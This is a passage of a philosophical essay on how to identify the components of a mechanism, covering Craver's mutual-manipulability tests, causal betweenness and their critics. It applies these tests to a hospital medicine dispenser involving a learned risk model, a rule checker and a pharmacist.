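One response is to give up the fourth step and accept that being a component is a special kind of causing. Bert Leuridan defended this in 2012, arguing that anyone who adopts Woodward's theory has to call mutually manipulable things causes of one another. Baumgartner and Gebharter agree that this avoids the argument, but the result is strange. The folding and the potassium release would cause each other instantaneously while overlapping in time, and every other mechanism would involve the same kind of mutual causation.

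Another response is to relax the definition of an intervention. Woodward himself proposed in 2011 that an intervention may also change whatever its target supervenes on, so touching the mimosa would count as one. But he relaxed his definition of a cause in the same way. Baumgartner and Gebharter show that the folding would then count as a cause of the potassium release, which contradicts the assumption that the two aren't causally related. They fix this by requiring that a cause can change strictly before its effect, which rules out causation between a whole and its parts because they change together.

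This makes the test consistent, but they point out that it no longer provides evidence that a part belongs. If a touch affects both the folding and the release, the touch alone explains why they occur together, without one being part of the other. They propose looking for a pattern across many interventions. If every cause of the folding that researchers can find also changes something in the cells, the best explanation is that those changes make up the folding. If the two were merely separate effects of a touch, researchers should eventually find a way to produce one without the other. Michael Baumgartner and Lorenzo Casini based their rival theory, No De-Coupling, on a similar idea.

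Krickel objects that such a search never gives a definite answer, because the next intervention might always turn out differently. She also objects that the criterion applies to a set of parts rather than to single parts. Each way of changing the whole must change at least one member of the set, so a useless member might pass along with useful ones. Hitting a moving car with a huge hammer both stops the car and breaks the windscreen, and she thinks Baumgartner and Gebharter can't explain why the windscreen isn't a component of the driving. This seems a little too quick, since they still require mutual manipulability as well, and breaking the windscreen by itself wouldn't stop the car. The objection about indefiniteness is harder to answer, because investigators trying to find out whether one person took part in one event can't wait until someone has tried every possible way of bringing the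 event about.

### Intervening on the start condition

Craver and colleagues agree that nobody can ideally intervene on a whole with respect to its own parts, but they deny that the experiments require this. A researcher who taps a worm's head brings about the start condition for the worm's retreat, and the retreat follows without her intervening on it directly. Craver already wrote in his 2007 book that one intervenes on a behaviour by providing the conditions under which it regularly occurs, but his diagram showed the intervention as an arrow into the whole. In the 2021 diagram, the arrow goes into the start condition, ψin.

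Following suggestions from Harinen and another philosopher, Emily Prychitko, they redescribe the experiments in terms of three things instead of two: the start condition, the part's activity and the end condition. The table shows what a researcher would do with ALML, one of the worm's touch neurons.

| Experiment | What the researcher does | Result that counts in favour | Causal claim it supports |
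|---|---|---|---|
| Inhibit | Removes or silences ALML, then taps the head | The worm doesn't back away, or does so differently | The tap needs ALML's firing to produce the retreat |
| Stimulate | Sends an artificial current into ALML | The worm backs away | ALML's firing can cause the retreat |
| Activate from the start condition | Taps the head and records from ALML as the worm backs away | ALML fires | The tap causes ALML to fire when it produces the retreat |

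A fourth condition, Matching, requires ALML's activity to be of the same kind, and within overlapping ranges, in all three experiments. Craver and colleagues hold that meeting all four conditions is enough to establish that a part is a component. Neither the part's activity nor the end condition has to be all-or-nothing. If a worm without ALML backs away only half as far, this may count as a changed end condition, provided we described the end condition in enough detail for the distance to matter.

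Each experiment rules out a kind of mistake that the others would not. Suppose a neuron fires whenever something touches the worm's head but sends its signal only to cells that have nothing to do with movement. The third experiment would show that the neuron is active at every touch, and the first would show that the worm retreats just as well without it.

The second experiment is needed for cases like a startled rabbit. The rabbit's heart races as it runs, and the rabbit couldn't run if we stopped its heart, so the heart seems to pass the first and third experiments. But speeding up the heart with a pacemaker wouldn't make the rabbit run away, so we haven't shown that the racing heart is a step between the fright and the running.

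Without the third experiment, a neuron that fires steadily whether or not anyone touches the worm could count as part of the mechanism. The muscles may need its steady signal to work, and forcing it to fire much faster may set them off. It would then pass the first two experiments although the tap does nothing to it. A recording taken only during the retreat would still show the neuron firing, so the researcher needs to compare it with a recording from a worm that isn't retreating. Craver and colleagues treat experiments that suppress the behaviour as the controls for the third experiment.

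With these experiments, touching the mimosa only has to be an ideal intervention on the touch with respect to the potassium, rather than on the folding, as before. They also let us test Baumgartner and Gebharter's worry that the touch might produce the folding and the potassium release separately. Researchers can chemically block the channels through which potassium leaves the cells, then touch the plant. If the release were only a by-product of the touch, the leaves would fold as usual.

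The reply works only if the end condition is a separate event from the part's activity. If we defined the end of the process as "the leaves have folded and their cells have lost pressure", the loss of pressure would be part of the end condition, and asking whether it causes the end condition would bring back the old confusion. This is easy to avoid for a neuron near the start of the process, but harder for the worm's muscles, whose contraction is very close to the backward movement itself. The remedy is to describe the end more narrowly, for instance as the worm's head reaching a certain distance from the point where it was touched.

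Meeting the four conditions is sufficient but not necessary for a part to belong to the mechanism. The experiments can't detect some components, including some standing conditions and backups, and there is other evidence for membership. Craver and colleagues mention patterns of correlation, the order in which events occur, and facts about structure, such as two neurons having no connection. In a machine, a network plan showing that one program can't send anything to another would be similar evidence. It would count against a direct path from the first to the second, but a path through a third program or a person reading a screen would remain possible.

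### Why the activities have to match

Craver and colleagues give two cases to show that the three experiments are not enough. Both cases depend on how loosely we describe what a part does.

A researcher touches a worm's head with a hair and finds that a certain neuron becomes "activated", firing in bursts, as the worm retreats. Later she "activates" the same neuron with a current that makes it fire continuously, 80 times a second, and the worm turns. The word refers to a different activity in each result. She has shown only that touch causes one activity and that a different activity causes movement. Because she never produced the bursts herself, we don't know whether they affect the worm's movement.

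In the other case, two causal links involve different amounts of the same variable. Brushing the worm's head makes ALML fire faster, and using an electrode to make it fire much faster still can poison and kill the neuron. But brushing a worm with a hair can't kill ALML, because it doesn't raise the firing rate into the range that causes death. If we recorded only that the firing rate rose in both experiments, we would wrongly join the two links and conclude that brushing can kill the neuron.

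The second case is a vivid but imperfect example. Brushing never ends in the neuron's death, so there is no process leading from one to the other, and no components to look for. The case with the bursts is better in this respect because the worm does retreat after the touch, and the only question is whether this neuron played any part in the retreat.

Matching applies to the inhibition experiment too. Suppose a touch raises a neuron's firing from ten times a second to twenty, and a researcher silences the neuron. If the worm then fails to retreat, this may show only that the neuron has to fire at some rate for the worm to retreat. To find out whether the increase matters, she would have to hold the rate at ten while she touches the worm.

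Craver and colleagues admit that the condition is vague. They have no general account of when two activities are of the same kind, or of how much two ranges must overlap. The gap is tolerable for neurons, because researchers can measure bursts and rates and argue about them. "The same kind" is much harder to define for a person's judgement. Someone who approves an order because an experimenter told her to may press the same key as someone who approves it after reading the patient's notes.

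### Causal betweenness

The four conditions are a way to find out whether something is a component. Craver and colleagues separate this question from the question of what makes something a component. They complain that critics treated mutual manipulability as an answer to the second question when Craver had offered it only as an answer to the first. Their answer to the second is causal betweenness. The start condition produces the end condition by causing the part's activity, which in turn helps to cause the end condition.

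Betweenness relates three events, whereas ordinary causation relates two. When the neuron ALML fires after a tap and the worm backs away, the firing is the event between the tap and the backward movement. We call the neuron a component because it is what fires.

ALML's firing can therefore be both a cause and a part. It causes the backward movement, ψout, and is part of the whole retreat, ψ. Saying that the firing is "necessary for the retreat" may mean either claim, and Craver and colleagues think this wording usually conflates the two. Harinen's "causal inbetweenness" is a forerunner of this idea, but he concluded from it that an important group of the relations between levels in a mechanism is causal after all.

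The notion is older than the new mechanists. Hans Reichenbach tried to define it with probabilities in a book that appeared in 1956. Roughly, an event B lies between A and C if two things hold:

P(C | B) > P(C | A)

P(C | A and B) = P(C | B)

The first line means that C is more likely given B than given A. The second means that once we know B has happened, learning about A doesn't change how likely C is. For the worm, the retreat is more likely given that ALML has fired than given only a tap, and once we know ALML has fired, learning about the tap doesn't change how likely the retreat is.

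Wesley Salmon showed in 1980 that the definition fails for outcomes that come about in an unlikely way. For example, a football may go into the goal off the referee's head. Hitting the referee made the goal less likely than it was when the player took the shot, so the first line of the definition is false, even though the ball reached the goal by way of the referee. Salmon concluded that we also need a continuous causal process running from the first event to the last. Craver and colleagues agree, and hold that B lies between A and C only if A contributes to producing B and B contributes to producing C.

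Craver and colleagues leave open what "producing" amounts to. Many accounts explain it through basic physical processes, which suits the motion of a football better than a mechanism that works by prevention. A safety catch works by stopping something from happening, and releasing a brake makes a difference by removing what was stopping the motion. Such cases are common in biology, and they say any good account has to allow for them. The gap is more serious for machines under human supervision than for worms, because the supervisor's main contribution is often to stop something or let it go ahead.

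Causal betweenness is close to what statisticians and computer scientists call mediation. A new training course for nurses might reduce mistakes because it makes them check doses more often. Researchers studying mediation would ask how much of the course's effect comes through the extra checking and how much comes in other ways. Craver and colleagues connect the idea to the work of the computer scientist Judea Pearl, who developed methods for effects that come in degrees. In their terms, a component is something through which the start condition has some or all of its effect on the end condition. For example, if two neurons each pass on some of the signal from the tap, both lie between the tap and the retreat.

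The move from wholes to processes also let them drop Craver's first condition, that the candidate must be a part of the whole, though they mention this only in a note, as a side benefit. As Leuridan had pointed out, if the "whole" is just the collection of everything involved in the process, each component is trivially a part of it. The condition can exclude a candidate only if someone has already identified the whole in some other way.

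This change is the most useful one for a system made up of people and machines, because nobody has to name an acting object before applying the test. Under the 2007 test, the pharmacist would fail at once if the hospital named the cabinet as the acting object. If it named the ward, she would meet the condition, but so would the beds and the visitors. Under the 2021 test, the result depends on whether the order affected what she did and whether what she did affected the release.

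A part's distance from the rest of a mechanism doesn't affect whether it belongs. If a hospital's order went to a contractor in another city for approval, both the contractor and the servers that carried the request could be components of the mechanism behind the order's release, even though the contractor isn't part of the hospital.

### Krickel's repair

Krickel answers the impossibility objection differently and keeps the parthood condition. She agrees that a part can't cause the whole behaviour it belongs to, but says that it can cause a later stage of that behaviour, since the two happen at different times. On her account, something is a component if it is a spatial part of the acting thing, some stage of the behaviour causes its activity, and its activity causes some stage of the behaviour. Her example is a mouse swimming through a pool of cloudy water in search of a hidden platform.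 Where the researcher puts the mouse into the water affects the activity of its hippocampus, a brain region involved in memory for places, and that activity affects when the mouse finds the platform. The mouse's stomach may be active at the same time, but changing where the mouse starts doesn't affect the stomach, and changing the stomach doesn't affect the swim.

Krickel's conditions and those of Craver and colleagues will often identify the same components. Both require the part's activity to be an effect of something early in the process and a cause of something later. For a hospital, though, the spatial condition would again require us to decide which acting thing the pharmacist is a part of. Krickel's account also treats the first and last parts of a process as a special problem, since no stage comes before the first part or after the last. She responds by dividing the behaviour into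 finer stages until one does.

Krickel is more explicit than Craver and colleagues about a practical difficulty in studying any single event. Her account concerns one particular swim, and nobody can intervene on a swim that is over. She proposes comparing cases that are as similar as possible, for example two swims that differ only in what the hippocampus was doing at a certain moment. To support a general claim about mice, researchers have to repeat the comparison with many animals, because any one of them may be unusual. Krickel imagines a mouse with a stomach so weak that it growls whenever the mouse moves quickly, loudly enough to affect how the mouse moves next. In that mouse the growling would be a component of the movement, even though it isn't one in mice generally.

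## The tests applied to a medicine dispenser

The pharmacist, the standing rule and the dispenser's two programs matter because together they can stop an order. The tests are therefore easiest to try on a successful stop, which starts when a dangerous order enters the queue and ends when the cabinet withholds the dose. The night the pharmacist let a harmful order through is easier to understand once we know how the parts behave when they all work as they should.

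### The dispenser as a set of equations

We can describe each part with a variable that is 1 if something happens and 0 if it doesn't, and give each variable an equation for what it depends on.

| Variable | What the value 1 means | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| D | The order is dangerous | Set from outside |
| M | The learned model flags the order | M = D |
| R | The rule checker flags the order | R = D |
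| T | The rule that flagged orders go to the pharmacist is in force | Set from outside, normally 1 |
| F | The system refers the order to the pharmacist | F = T and (M or R) |
| P | The pharmacist presses hold | P = F |
| L | The alert log records the flag | L = F |
| H | The cabinet withholds the dose | Design A: H = P. Design B: H = F and P |

The designs differ in the authority the hospital gives the pharmacist. In design A the hold button works on any order in the queue, flagged or not. In design B it works only on orders the system has referred to her, so she can confirm a flag but can't stop an order on her own initiative.

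The programs and the pharmacist on a real ward would be less reliable than they are in the equations, where both programs flag every dangerous order and no safe ones, and the pharmacist holds every order referred to her and no others. On the night of the harmful release, the rule checker missed the high dose and the pharmacist let the order through, so neither R = D nor P = F was true.

Yes/no variables can also hide a mismatch. Suppose the learned model gives each order a risk score out of 100 and flags it at 50. A dangerous order raises the score from 10 to 40, and an engineer who forces the score up to 90 triggers a referral. If M meant "the score went up", dangerous orders would seem to reach the pharmacist through the model, although none scores high enough to be flagged. Letting M stand for the flag itself avoids the problem. We will assume that Matching holds for the other parts too.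 For the pharmacist, the activity to be matched is pressing hold, whatever her reason.

### Running the experiments

To force a part on or off, we replace its equation. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains this procedure, which comes from Judea Pearl. To switch off the learned model, we replace M = D with M = 0 and leave the other equations alone. We then send in a dangerous order, so D = 1. The rule checker still flags it, so R = 1 and F = 1. The pharmacist presses hold, so H = 1 and the cabinet withholds the dose, as it would with the model running.

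Craver and colleagues give a version of their three tests for things that are either on or off. In the inhibition test, H should be 0 when D is 1 and the part is off. In the stimulation test, H should be 1 when we force the part on. In the activation test, the part should be on when D and H are both 1.

Stimulation is informative only if the order is safe, because H would be 1 anyway with a dangerous one. Activation needs a control, so we also send in a safe order and require the part to be off. Otherwise the standing rule, which is always on, would pass the activation test.

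| Part | Inhibition (dangerous order, part forced off) | Stimulation (safe order, part forced on) | Activation (part's value with a safe order, then a dangerous one) |
|---|---|---|---|
| M, learned model | Fails: H stays 1 | Passes: H becomes 1 | Passes: 0, then 1 |
| R, rule checker | Fails: H stays 1 | Passes: H becomes 1 | Passes: 0, then 1 |
| T, standing rule | Passes: H becomes 0 | Fails: H stays 0 | Fails: 1, then 1 |
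| F, referral | Passes: H becomes 0 | Passes: H becomes 1 | Passes: 0, then 1 |
| P, pharmacist, design A | Passes: H becomes 0 | Passes: H becomes 1 | Passes: 0, then 1 |
| P, pharmacist, design B | Passes: H becomes 0 | Fails: H stays 0 | Passes: 0, then 1 |
| L, alert log | Fails: H stays 1 | Fails: H stays 0 | Passes: 0, then 1 |

The other five parts get the same results in both designs.

The referral passes all the tests. If we block it, the dispenser releases the dose, and if we refer a harmless order by hand, the pharmacist holds it. According to *Rethinking interlevel experiments*, an article on the 2021 tests, passing them establishes only causal mediation. The order's danger has its effect through the referral, and there is no separate relation between part and whole for the tests to detect. This may disappoint philosophers who wanted constitution to be something other than causation,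 but it matters little to a hospital that wants to know whether the danger had its effect through a given program or person.

The standing rule passes only the inhibition test. If the hospital suspends the rule, flagged orders aren't referred and the dispenser releases the dose. But when an order is safe, the rule is already in force and there is nothing to refer. The alert log passes only the activation test, because deleting an entry doesn't stop the pharmacist from seeing the order, and adding a false one doesn't cause a referral. These results fit the rule being a standing condition and the log being a by-product, though failing a test doesn't by itself prove that a part is irrelevant.

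### What the pharmacist may do

In the equations, the pharmacist presses hold exactly when the system refers an order to her. F and P therefore always have the same value in normal running, so "H = P" and "H = F and P" give the same result, and a year of records would look the same under either design. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the general point with two sets of equations that imply the same correlations but different results when someone intervenes on one of the variables. To tell the two designs apart, we would have to get the pharmacist to press hold on an order that nobody has flagged. The cabinet would withhold the dose in design A and release it in design B.

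So whether the pharmacist passes the tests depends on a permission she never uses, even though that permission has no bearing on referred orders. Once the system has referred an order, F = 1, and the equation for design B reduces to H = P, the same as for design A. The harmful order was referred, so the pharmacist had the same power over it in both designs. She fails the stimulation test in design B because of what she can't do about orders the system hasn't referred.

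This result has some merit. In design B the pharmacist can't start a hold, just as a pacemaker on the startled rabbit's heart can't make the rabbit run, and the stimulation test was meant to detect such cases.

Baumgartner and Casini (2025), in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, give an opposing argument. Activation shows that the start condition makes a difference to the part, and inhibition shows that the part makes a difference to the end condition. Together they establish a causal path from start to end through the part. If "causally between" just means "on such a path", then either bottom-up experiment would be enough, and Craver and colleagues require one more experiment than they need. By this argument, the pharmacist is also on the path in design B.

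This argument seems the better one for the dispenser. A dangerous order affects the cabinet partly by affecting the pharmacist, and in both designs the cabinet withholds medicine only if she presses the button. But the same reasoning puts the rabbit's heart on a path from the fright to the running, so these experiments alone can't justify including the pharmacist and leaving out the heart.

### Switching off the backup

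The learned model and the rule checker both fail the inhibition test because each backs up the other. Craver and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in their test and give the kidneys as an example. One kidney can keep the blood at the right concentration, so removing the other usually changes nothing that a researcher would measure.

The tests establish that the referral is a component, but not that either program that could have caused it is a component. If the hospital had first bought the learned model without the rule checker, R would have been 0 for every order and the model would have passed all three tests. Once the hospital added the rule checker, the model would have failed the inhibition test, although its code had not changed. A supplier could therefore keep its model off the list of established components by installing a second program beside it.

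The result also depends on how finely we divide the system. If we treat the two programs as a single part, "screening", which is on if either of them flags the order, that part passes all three tests, though neither program passes on its own. If we force screening off, nothing reaches the pharmacist and the dose goes out. If we force it on, she holds a safe order. Dangerous orders also switch it on, while safe ones don't.

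Geneticists have a way to deal with this problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a group of genes that produces a trait, and a second group that becomes active and produces the same trait if the first is inactivated. To find out what the first group does, the geneticist keeps the second inactive and varies the first. She then keeps the first inactive and varies the second.

For the dispenser, we replace R = D with R = 0 and keep R at 0 while we repeat all three tests on the learned model.

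- **Inhibition:** with a dangerous order and the model forced off, both programs are silent. F = 0, the pharmacist doesn't press hold, and H = 0.
- **Stimulation:** with a safe order and the model forced on, F = 1, she presses hold, and H = 1.
- **Activation:** the model is off for a safe order and on for a dangerous one, and in the second case H = 1.

The model passes every test when the rule checker is off. The rule checker also passes every test when we switch the model off. The backup has to be off during these tests. If the rule checker were stuck at 1, every order would go to the pharmacist whatever the model did, and the model would seem to make no difference.

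When both programs flag an order, switching one of them off changes the night we are asking about slightly. The repaired test then shows that the learned model can alert the pharmacist to the danger by itself. It doesn't show that the dose would have gone out without the model, and in fact it wouldn't have. The night of the harmful release needs no such adjustment, because the rule checker had missed the order and R was already 0. The referral depended entirely on the learned model's flag.

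Baumgartner and Casini think a standard method handles the kidney example easily. The researcher blocks the other route, keeps everything else stable, and checks whether changing the start condition still changes the outcome. With the rule checker off, a safe order gives H = 0 and a dangerous one gives H = 1, so the order's danger must be affecting H through the model. This method takes one comparison instead of three tests, but it assumes we already know all the routes. Suppose the pharmacist in design A also looks through the queue on another screen and spots dangerous orders herself. The comparison would come out the same, and we would wrongly attribute the whole effect to the model. The repaired inhibition test would reveal the mistake, because the cabinet would still withhold the dose with both programs off.

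Disabling things doesn't get every part onto the list. No other variable depends on L, so the log makes no difference to the dose whatever we disable. T is set from outside, so a dangerous order never changes it. We could similarly hold the referral on while forcing the pharmacist in design B to press the button. The cabinet would then withhold the dose, but only because we had supplied the referral that a dangerous order would have produced. This shows only that the outcome depends on her once there is a referral, which the inhibition test had already shown. If we allowed this, we could also make the rabbit's heart pass by stimulating the nerves to its legs at the same time.

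### The same setting for every test

The results in the table assume that the standing rule is in force whenever we test another part. If an engineer ran the stimulation test on the learned model while the hospital had suspended the rule, a flag would produce no referral and the model would wrongly fail the test. Baumgartner and Casini show with a set of equations that mixing settings can also wrongly count in a part's favour.

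We can adapt their example to a different dispenser, which has three settings and an automatic lock that responds to every dangerous order.

| Setting | What the pharmacist does | What makes the cabinet withhold the dose |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Presses hold on every order, dangerous or not | The lock and her button together |
| 2 | Never presses hold unless someone makes her | Her button alone |
| 3 | Presses hold on dangerous orders only | The lock alone, because her button is disconnected |

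Suppose we run the inhibition test in setting 1. We send in a dangerous order and stop her from pressing hold, and the dose goes out. We run the stimulation test in setting 2 by making her press hold on a safe order, and the cabinet withholds it. We run the activation test in setting 3, where she presses hold for a dangerous order but not for a safe one, and the cabinet withholds the dangerous dose. She has passed all three tests, and she did the same thing each time, so Matching holds as well.

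But the danger of an order does not affect the cabinet through her in any setting. In setting 1 she would have pressed hold anyway, in setting 2 she takes no notice of the danger, and in setting 3 her button does nothing. Baumgartner and Casini conclude that the four conditions are not sufficient if being between start and end means belonging to one continuous process.

The 2021 conditions don't forbid running the three tests in three different settings and combining the results, though one could object that nobody would do this. Craver's 2007 wording limited both manipulations to "the conditions relevant to the request for explanation", but Craver and colleagues left this phrase out of the new version. Requiring a single setting for all the tests would block the example. This requirement would be easy to meet when the tests concern two programs and a cabinet, but much harder for investigators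 who test people or piece together results from different shifts.

### The 2007 test on the same parts

Craver's older test requires less, since either stimulating or inhibiting the part is enough for its bottom-up half. We can carry out the top-down half by changing the start condition, as in the activation test. We can meet the parthood condition by treating the ward, including its computers, as the thing that acts.

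| Part | Some bottom-up change works | Some top-down change works | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| M and R, the two programs | Yes, stimulation | Yes | Relevant |
| T, standing rule | Yes, inhibition | No | Undecided |
| F, referral | Yes, both | Yes | Relevant |
| P, pharmacist, design A | Yes, both | Yes | Relevant |
| P, pharmacist, design B | Yes, inhibition | Yes | Relevant |
| L, alert log | No | Yes | Undecided |

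The older test needs no modification to identify the learned model and the rule checker as relevant, and the pharmacist's authority does not affect the result. None of the six parts fails both halves of the test, so none meets Craver's condition for being irrelevant.

The result for the programs depends on which conditions count as relevant. If we want to know how the ward handles orders in general, safe orders count, and forcing the model to flag one changes how the ward handles it. If we ask only how the ward stopped a particular dangerous order, the model was already on, so the only change left is to switch it off. That does nothing while the rule checker is running, so the model fails the bottom-up half of the test.

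The pharmacist counts as part of the mechanism on either reading, because stopping her from pressing hold changes what happens to a dangerous order in both designs. But the rabbit's heart also passes the older test, so passing that test alone does not show that something belongs to the mechanism.

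## Rules, backups and operators who did nothing

The tests gave mixed results for the dispenser's alert log, its standing rule and its two programs. People often argue about such parts after an accident. Failing one of the four conditions that Craver and colleagues set doesn't settle whether a part belongs to the mechanism, so an inquiry that used only these conditions could include people and programs but never rule any out.

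Baumgartner and Casini think this gives up the main purpose of Craver's 2007 theory. Craver wanted to tell good explanations in neuroscience from bad ones, and he held that a good explanation describes all and only the relevant parts. To show that an explanation mentions too much, we need a way to rule out parts as irrelevant.

### By-products

One of Craver's examples of what a mechanism excludes comes from brain imaging. MRI researchers routinely see blood flow in the brain increase while someone works on a mental task. Preventing the increase wouldn't prevent the person from doing the task, so Craver concluded that the increase is not part of the mechanism.

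The dispenser's alert log is similar, since deleting an entry makes no difference to the dose. Investigators may still rely heavily on it, because a by-product can be good evidence of what a process did without being a step in it. A small design change would make the log a component. If the pharmacist's screen took its list of flagged orders from the log, deleting an entry would hide the order from her, and the cabinet would release the dose.

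The blood-flow example also matters in the dispute about whether the 2007 test was meant to exclude parts. Craver states that a part is irrelevant if neither manipulation works. Blood flow does change when someone starts the task, so by that condition its relevance should remain open. Yet Craver excluded it because the bottom-up half of the test failed. From this and similar passages, Baumgartner and Casini infer that he meant to exclude every part that fails either half. They add that he used the test to find the boundaries of mechanisms, which is impossible with a condition that is only sufficient.

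In defence, Craver and colleagues point to his wording. He repeatedly calls the test sufficient, writes "if" rather than "only if", and gives counterexamples to show that a component need not pass it. They are right about the stated conditions, since the one about irrelevance implies only that a component must pass at least one half of the test. But Baumgartner and Casini seem right about how he used the test, because his verdict on blood flow doesn't follow from those conditions.

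For an inquiry, having a justified way to exclude things matters more than what Craver meant in 2007. A failed experiment isn't enough to exclude something, because the learned model also fails the inhibition test, even though its flag was one of the two that sent the order to the pharmacist. The case for excluding the log is stronger, because nothing that affects the release reads it. On a real ward, an engineer could establish this from the program code and the network plan. If no program or person gets information from the log before the dose leaves the cabinet, the log can't be on a route from the order to the release.

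### What "between" means

This way of excluding the log assumes that components lie causally between the start and end of the process. Baumgartner and Casini object that Craver and colleagues never make clear what "causally between" means. They find three readings, which they call the path, process and modulation interpretations, and argue that none fits the four conditions.

On the path reading, a part lies between the start and end conditions if some change in the start condition affects the part and some change in the part affects the end condition. Two of the three experiments would then be enough, as we saw with the pharmacist. The Matching condition would also be unnecessary, because it wouldn't matter whether the part had the same level of activity in both links.

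The path reading also counts too many things as between. In an example that Baumgartner and Casini take from the statistical literature, the drug finasteride lowers testosterone, and testosterone below a certain threshold makes hair grow. If the drug can't lower testosterone as far as the threshold, there is still a path from the drug through testosterone to hair growth, but taking the drug doesn't make anyone's hair grow. A learned model would be on such a path if its risk score rose for a dangerous order, but never far enough to raise a flag.

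On the process reading, the same state of the part has to be both an effect of the start condition and a cause of the end condition. This is closer to what Craver and colleagues say about one event producing the next, and it gives Matching a purpose. But the four conditions are then no longer sufficient, as Baumgartner and Casini show with an example involving three contexts. We adapted their example above to a dispenser with an automatic lock and three settings, in which the pharmacist passed every test even though the danger of an order never affected the cabinet through her.

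Equations show why this happens. Let D = 1 if the order is dangerous, K = 1 if the lock engages, P = 1 if the pharmacist presses hold, and H = 1 if the cabinet withholds the dose. The lock engages for every dangerous order, so K = D in all three settings.

| Setting | Pharmacist | Cabinet | With the lock held fixed, does D affect H? | With the pharmacist held fixed, does D affect H? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
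| 1 | P = 1 | H = K and P | No | Yes, if P is fixed at 1 |
| 2 | P = 0 | H = P | No | No |
| 3 | P = D | H = K | No | Yes |

The danger of an order affects the pharmacist only in setting 3, and the pharmacist affects the cabinet only in settings 1 and 2, so the two links never work at the same time. The pharmacist passes because we ran each experiment in a setting where the link it tests was working. The last two columns give the results of the route-blocking test that Baumgartner and Casini recommend. With the lock held fixed, the danger of the order never changes the outcome, so there is no working route through the pharmacist and only the lock is a component.

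An inquiry can use this result even if it never runs the full test. It has to show that flags could reach the pharmacist and that the pharmacist could stop doses on the night in question, with the software settings and the button as they were then. Showing that both links generally work isn't enough.

### Rules, thresholds and staffing

The bottom bracket of a bicycle holds the spindle that connects the two crank arms. Craver and colleagues take pushing the pedals as the start condition and the bicycle's forward movement as the end condition. If we remove the bracket, pedalling no longer moves the bicycle, so the bracket passes the inhibition test. But on a flat road we can't make the bicycle move by acting on the bracket, and pedalling doesn't change the bracket, so it fails the other two tests. They call such a part a standing condition and think that every mechanism has some. In the worm,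 for example, a touch makes the neuron ALML fire, but ALML's existence doesn't depend on the touch.

They nevertheless count the bracket as a component because it is part of an event between the pedalling and the moving. Baumgartner and Casini point out that this is a change from 2007, when Craver treated the beating heart of someone completing word stems as a background condition, not a component, even though the task requires it.

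The standing rule relates to the dispenser roughly as the bracket does to the bicycle, and so do many other things that hospital managers decide. If they raise the learned model's threshold for flagging an order from 50 to 70, some dangerous orders will go through without a flag, but no single order changes the threshold. Staffing is another example. On a night without a pharmacist, every flagged dose goes out, but the order doesn't affect who is on the rota.

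Whether something is a standing condition depends on where the process starts and ends. Suppose the managers review the flags every month and raise the threshold when pharmacists complain about false alarms. If the process is the handling of one order on one night, the threshold is a standing condition. If the process runs from the first order of the year to the last release, the threshold lies causally between its start and end, because earlier orders affect the threshold and the threshold affects later releases.

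The bracket counts as causally between only on a looser reading, on which "between" also covers whatever can modify the process. Baumgartner and Casini call this the modulation interpretation and compare the bracket with the oxygen in a forest. A burning match makes a difference to whether the forest catches fire only if there is oxygen, but the match doesn't cause the oxygen to be there, and the two are separate causes of the fire.

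Causal modellers call such an arrangement a collider and can detect it easily. Normally, we can't infer anything about the state of the bracket from whether someone is pedalling. But if we know that the bicycle isn't moving and then learn that the rider is pedalling hard, we have reason to suspect the bracket. If Craver and colleagues meant to include standing conditions of this sort, they didn't need a new criterion, because a test for routes combined with a test for colliders would have found those conditions.

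The more serious objection is that this reading makes little sense of the word "between". To be causally between the pedalling and the movement, the bracket would have to be causally related to both, but pedalling doesn't affect it. The bracket is in the right place at the right time, and so are the tyres. Their friction also affects the movement and isn't an effect of pedalling. Baumgartner and Casini consider the reply that the bracket belongs to what realises or grounds the process, perhaps as a legal principle grounds a court's ruling. The comparison suits a hospital rule better than a bicycle part. They answer that what grounds a causal process is not itself a cause or an effect within it, so the bracket would still not be causally between the pedalling and the movement.

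We could drop the claim that every component is between and also count the standing conditions of what is between as components. Baumgartner and Casini argue that the number of components would then grow enormously. Gravity, oxygen, moderate temperatures and the forces that hold atoms together are standing conditions of almost everything that happens on earth. The dispenser's mechanism would have to include the electricity supply and the air the pharmacist breathes. Requiring the conditions to hold while the process is under way doesn't help, because gravity and road friction are present the whole time the bicycle is moving.

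The natural way to count the bracket but not gravity as part of the mechanism is to say that the bracket is part of the bicycle. Craver could have said this in 2007, but he and his colleagues have since given up the parthood condition. They must therefore either count far too much as part of the mechanism or bring back the object, here the bicycle, that they had dispensed with. They have no obvious reply. In closing they acknowledge the problem, remarking that there may be "more than one way to lie causally between" the ends of a process, but they don't solve it.

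Kaiser, another mechanist, rejects the claim that all the activities in a mechanism must involve change, because some mechanisms depend on properties staying as they are. For a nerve cell to send its signal, for instance, certain channels have to remain open for a while. *Beyond Componential Constitution in the Brain* goes further and proposes replacing the notion of a component with a broader one, the "enabling constraint". The paper rests on a case study of starburst amacrine cells, motion-sensitive cells in the retina whose function depends on structure in a way that seems not to fit the usual account. "Enabling constraint" describes the standing rule well, because the rule restricts where flagged orders may go and so enables the pharmacist to stop them.

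In *Constitution and Causation in Mechanisms*, Kistler (2025) attributes the difficulty to an unjustified assumption that only changes can be causes. He argues that if we drop the requirement that components be activities, the same experiments that identify active parts will identify stable ones. This seems too optimistic. The inhibition experiment works on a stable part, but Kistler's own criterion also requires a component to be an effect of the start condition, and pedalling doesn't cause the bracket to hold firm. The paper doesn't discuss Baumgartner and Casini's argument about gravity. It appeared in December 2025, but the journal had accepted it two months before their critique came out.

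A practical solution is to keep two lists, one of the parts through which the order had its effect and one of the conditions under which it did so. An observation by Baumgartner and Casini supports this. What Craver and colleagues now call the phenomenon is a relation between inputs and outputs. Tapping a worm changes the input, but changing the relation would take something like rewiring the worm's brain. Similarly, a doctor who sends in a dangerous order changes the input, whereas a manager who suspends the standing rule changes which orders end in a hold.

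The list of conditions needs a limit, or it will include gravity. An inquiry could restrict it to conditions that somebody at the hospital set and could have set differently, such as the rule, the threshold and the rota. This limit comes from an interest in what people can decide, not from a theory of mechanisms, so the inquirers should state it along with the start and end conditions.

### Two kidneys and two programs

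Kidneys are a different problem because both are clearly active. Craver and colleagues add that removing one might have a detectable effect in an experiment if we "really tax the system". Duplicate software needs a similar test. If an engineer switches off the learned model and sends in only crude overdoses, the rule checker will catch them all and the model will seem to make no difference. An order that is odd for a particular patient but within every limit on the fixed list would show the model's effect, because only the model could flag it. The two programs may back each other up for some orders and not for others.

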